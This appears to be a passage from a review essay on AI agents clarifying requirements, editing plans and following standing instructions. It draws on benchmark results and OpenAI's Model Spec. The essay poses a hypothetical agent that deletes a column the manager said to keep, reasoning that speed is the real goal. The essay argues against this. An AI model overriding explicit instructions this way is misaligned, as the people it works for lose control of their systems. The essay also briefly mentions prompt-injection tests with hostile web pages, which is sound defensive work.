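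| Model | Best wording | Correct decisions | Asked although the report was complete | Did not ask although details were missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 89% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Moderate | 84% | 24% | 9% |
| Deepseek-v2 | Neutral | 69% | 30% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Strong | 63% | 6% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 52% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Any | 50% | 0% | 100% |

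Stronger encouragement to ask questions affected the models differently. It made Sonnet 3.5 ask questions about 36 per cent of the complete reports, while Deepseek asked less often. A developer therefore can't rely on one sentence in the instructions to make a model judge well when to ask. The models tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at this.

Asking more questions did not always yield better information. Qwen asked an average of six questions per problem and Sonnet 4 asked four, but they obtained about the same amount of information, measured by how much the answers changed a numerical representation of the task's meaning. Sonnet 4 read the code first and asked only about what it could not find there. Deepseek often asked about technical details that the simulated user did not know. The shop manager probably wouldn't know which function writes the export file,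 but could easily say whether another program depends on the order of the file's columns.

Later work tries to reward useful questions. *ClarEval* (2026) scores eleven agents and penalises vague or redundant questions, on the grounds that one precise question is more useful than ten vague ones. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much different kinds of information affect success on software tasks, then uses the results to train models to ask better questions.

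Experiments with simulated users can count needless questions but can't measure the burden on a person, because a simulated user never gets tired or has anything else to do. In Lakhmani's cordon task, the robot's questions made participants miss events outside the building. For the shop manager, if a question arrives after office hours, the work may stop until morning.

### Requirements that never come up

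In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on larger jobs. They built 100 tasks from freelance commissions on Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. A simulated client knew all the requirements but revealed only what the agent asked about. When the agent had no more questions, it had to build the software without further help. It succeeded only if the software passed every test.

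Li and colleagues ran two of the models under all three conditions.

| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | All requirements at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62 per cent of the gap for Luna and about half of it for Flash. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models in the main comparison, completed 67 per cent of the tasks after asking questions.

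The agents could ask any number of questions, but they stopped too early. On average, they got the client to fully state only 34 to 54 per cent of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. They could work out some of the others from the project's files. But an agent has to suspect a requirement exists before it can ask about it, so it might never think to ask the shop manager about the accountant's deadline.

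In the terms of transparency research, the agent had to pull all information from the simulated client, which never pushed any. A real client might volunteer the most important points, so the experiment may underestimate what a conversation can achieve. The experiment also gave the agents an advantage they would not have in practice, because a second AI model checked the client's replies and sent some back for correction. At least 300 of the 4,418 first drafts (about 7 per cent) were wrong, even though the simulated client had the complete requirements. People make mistakes too, as Wright and colleagues' participants did when the robot questioned them.

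In another version of the test, where the agents could keep asking questions while they wrote the code, Luna's success rate fell from 49 to 26 per cent and Flash's from 39 to 13. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused their early assumptions with the client's later answers. In a separate test, the agents also explained the requirements less accurately, which indirectly supports this explanation.

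This result seems to conflict with the dynamic SAT model, which calls for exchange throughout the task, but it may only mean that the two language models were bad at combining new information with work they had already started. An agent also can't always finish the conversation before starting work. In the real conversations behind the tasks, clients stated on average about 69 per cent of their additional requirements in the first quarter of the exchange and the rest later.

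### Plans that the user can edit

A user who sees a draft plan can notice a wrong assumption that the agent would never have asked about. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a Microsoft research prototype that works this way. The agent can browse the web, write code and handle files, and the exchange runs as follows:

1. The user types a task. If the agent finds it unclear, it asks a question.
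2. The agent writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language.
3. The user edits the steps directly, comments on them or asks for a new plan. The agent revises the plan, and this continues until the user accepts it.
4. The agent starts work and shows its progress. The user can pause it at any time to type a correction or take over the web browser, then hand back control.
5. The agent regularly checks whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still works. If the plan has failed, the agent proposes another for approval.
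6. Before an action that it may be unable to undo, such as uploading a file, the agent asks for permission.
7. The user checks the result and can save the plan to use again, much as an operator reuses a play.

The ability to pause and redirect the agent resembles the privileged loop of the dynamic SAT model. In the shop example, a step in the plan might read, "Save a copy of the orders every hour and export from the copy." If the manager needed live data, this step would reveal the misunderstanding before the agent wrote any code, provided the manager realised what it implied. A manager who did not know that a saved copy goes out of date might approve the step.

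Mozannar and colleagues first tested the prototype with simulated users on 162 questions from GAIA, a set of research tasks for AI assistants. Working alone, the agent answered 30.3 per cent correctly. With a simulated user who had a human-written method for solving each question, it answered 51.9 per cent correctly. It stopped to ask for help in only 10 per cent of the tasks. With a simulated user who had no such notes but used a more capable language model, it answered 42.6 per cent correctly.

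It is unclear how much of this improvement came from better plans. In 18 per cent of tasks with the better-informed simulated user, the agent failed to produce an answer and the user gave one instead. Those answers could account for much of the gain of about 22 percentage points. The test also could not show whether editing a plan helps people convey their priorities, because each GAIA question has one correct answer whatever the user prefers, so the simulated user contributed knowledge about how to do the task.

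A study with 12 people gives better evidence on that point. In hour-long sessions, they used the agent for three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing aquarium ticket prices. Seven often edited the plan before the work started, usually to add personal preferences. Several said it was easy to put a plan into words, and one said it was easier than making the plan themselves.

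Participants had less success changing the plan while the agent was carrying it out. Ten tried, with mixed results. One complained that the agent seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do". Four wanted to go back to a completed step, change it and run the task again from there. The system also asked people to approve changes they had just requested, which three found excessive. Participants gave the system a fairly good usability score of about 75 out of 100, but only five of the 12 agreed that they would like to use it often.

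Mozannar and colleagues designed the agent to interrupt people as little as possible. Once work has started, it asks for help or clarification only after its own attempts have failed. This saves the user's attention, but it does not catch mistakes that let the agent finish the task. In the aquarium task, the agent wrongly assumed that one participant lived outside Washington state. Residency affects the ticket price, but the agent still found a price, so it had no failure to report. Five participants wanted more clarifying questions when a task was underspecified, and two preferred to get several at once.

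### Standing written instructions

People who use an agent every day don't want to repeat the same limits in every request. Many coding agents therefore read an instruction file that developers keep with the project, often named AGENTS.md. The shop's file might tell the agent to preserve the order of the export's columns and leave the payments database alone. Like the preset weights in NASA's planner, such a file saves explanation later but can become outdated. It can also grow too long. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to revisit these files to avoid "bloated context", meaning too much text for the model to take into account.

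AI companies also write general instructions on how their models should interpret requests. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced a new version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

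OpenAI's statement in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) calls faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach". The Model Spec treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, but not the only one, and a new subsection explains how a model should also use earlier conversations, memories and other context to understand what someone wants. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026), a paper on measuring whether agents achieve the right outcome, expresses a similar view in its title. Assistance games similarly treat a person's actions as evidence of what the person wants.

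This approach helps when a request is incomplete. An agent that understood the purpose of the export would keep the columns in order without being told to. But an agent can read too much into a purpose. Suppose the manager has said not to change the columns, and the agent discovers that one apparently unused column causes most of the delay. It could conclude that the manager really wants speed and delete the column, without knowing that the accountant needs it once a year.

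Other parts of OpenAI's guidance count against that. In an earlier explanation of the Spec, OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. Models should instead follow applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, in an order of authority called the chain of command. The new version also has a section on human oversight, under which models should remain correctable and make errors and risks visible, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). The agent should therefore probably leave the column alone and tell the manager what it has found.

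In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and objects that many of its new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. The example of the unused column is moderately hard because the instruction conflicts with its apparent purpose.

OpenAI acknowledges that the models it has released "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick). *SWE-Clar* gives some idea of how well agents keep to written requirements over a long task, although it did not test instruction files. When given all the requirements from the start, Luna met 93 per cent of them and Flash met 91 per cent. But each task had about five requirements, so at least one failed in a quarter of Luna's tasks and 29 per cent of Flash's.

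Small failure rates add up over a long list of rules. An agent that kept each of 20 rules 93 per cent of the time would keep all 20 in only about 23 per cent of tasks if the failures were independent. Real failures tend to cluster in difficult tasks, so the true figure would probably be higher. Some of the failures in *SWE-Clar* were also programming mistakes rather than forgotten or ignored requirements.

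An agent can explain a requirement correctly and then break it. After the conversation with the client, Li and colleagues had one copy of the agent answer questions about the requirements while another built the software. Depending on the model, between 6 and 8 per cent of all requirements were explained correctly but failed the software test. In one case, Luna explained that a program should report an error if it received a badly formed record, but accept an empty one. The program it wrote turned the badly formed record into an empty one before checking it, so it never reported the error. An agent's ability to repeat its instructions correctly therefore doesn't show the user that it will follow them.

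### When a priority changes midway

Three hours into the agent's work on the export, the shop manager learns that auditors will also use the file, so it must now include every order up to the moment someone runs the export. The agent has built the export around a copy of the orders that is updated once an hour. The new export is fast, has its columns in the right order, and passes all the tests, but it can miss orders placed since the last update.

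The manager heard the news by telephone, so the agent has no reason to ask whether anything has changed. A useful message would be, "The export must now include every order up to the moment it runs, even if that takes ten minutes." This gives the new requirement and how much speed the manager would give up for it. "Make sure the data is current" would leave the agent to guess whether the old one-minute limit still applied.

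The agent must then work out which earlier decisions depended on the old priority. It must replace the hourly copy, change any test that accepts old data, and revise its estimate of how long the export will take. If the instruction file puts speed first, someone must correct that too, or the next task will start from the old priority. The dynamic SAT model describes the same kinds of dependencies between an agent's plan, reasoning and projections. Li and colleagues likewise recommend that agents update their records of the requirements, their plans and their checks when a later answer overturns an assumption.

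There is only weak evidence that agents adapt reliably when users change their priorities during a task. Mozannar and colleagues' participants had mixed success when they changed plans midway, and in *SWE-Clar* both models did worse when new information arrived during coding, but neither study was a controlled test of a change in priorities. When a real client had changed their mind, Li and colleagues used the final requirement throughout the task, and they leave changing requirements to future work. An experiment could give two groups of agents the same final requirements, but reveal one important priority to the second group only after it had finished half of the code.

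### How far the parallel with bidirectional transparency holds

The dynamic SAT model's argument for human disclosure applies almost unchanged to the shop manager, since the agent can't observe a phone call with the auditors. The software experiments also provide evidence that the scripted cordon tasks did not, because the simulated client's answers could change the result. Both Luna and Flash did far better with those answers.

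Unlike the squad robot, which could watch the soldiers, a language-model agent shares no physical scene with its user. They share only a workspace, such as a set of files or the browser window in Magentic-UI. The workspace holds a detailed record of the work but often contains little about the reasons for it.

Users also want to leave these agents alone for long periods, whereas participants in the cordon experiments worked alongside the robot the whole time. Several of Mozannar and colleagues' participants said they would want to run tasks in the background, and one said that constant watching "defeats the whole purpose". A supervisor who isn't watching may not notice for hours that the agent has misunderstood, and by then the agent may have done a lot of work based on the mistake. Stating priorities and limits at the start therefore matters more, and changing them later can mean redoing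 more work.

In the dynamic SAT model, one human has special power over the agent's decisions, but a language-model agent may receive instructions from several parties. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct an application within them, and users direct the work within the developers' limits. If the shop's software supplier has forbidden changes to the database, the manager can't override the ban by asking for a faster export. The agent therefore needs to know who gave an instruction as well as what it means.

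An agent that takes its instructions as text must separate its user's wishes from everything else it reads, because some text that looks like an instruction comes from people with no authority over the agent. Mozannar and colleagues tested their prototype against web pages containing risky instructions for any AI that tried to summarise them. NASA's sliders did not have this problem, because the planner took its priorities only from the control the operator moved.

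Researchers who study coding agents seem to have reached these problems through different earlier work. Neither Vijayvargiya and colleagues nor Li and colleagues cite Lyons or the papers on the SAT model. Their references include work on clarification in dialogue and on requirements engineering, the part of software development that identifies what a client needs. Mozannar and colleagues start from their own earlier list of challenges in human-agent communication, which covers communication in both directions and the need for common ground.

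The two fields could borrow each other's methods. Human-factors researchers could add a condition in which the agent has complete information from the start, as in the software experiments, to show the most that better communication could achieve. Researchers on coding agents could have real people answer the agent's questions while doing other work, and measure their workload and mistakes.

The similar phrase "bidirectional human-AI alignment", which Shen and colleagues use, has a broader meaning. One direction is fitting AI systems to human values and intentions. The other is helping people and society adapt to AI, for example by learning to understand it, judge it critically and work with it. This adaptation can take years and does not require anyone to tell a particular agent anything. The shop manager could take a course on the strengths and weaknesses of coding agents and still forget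 to tell the agent about the auditors.
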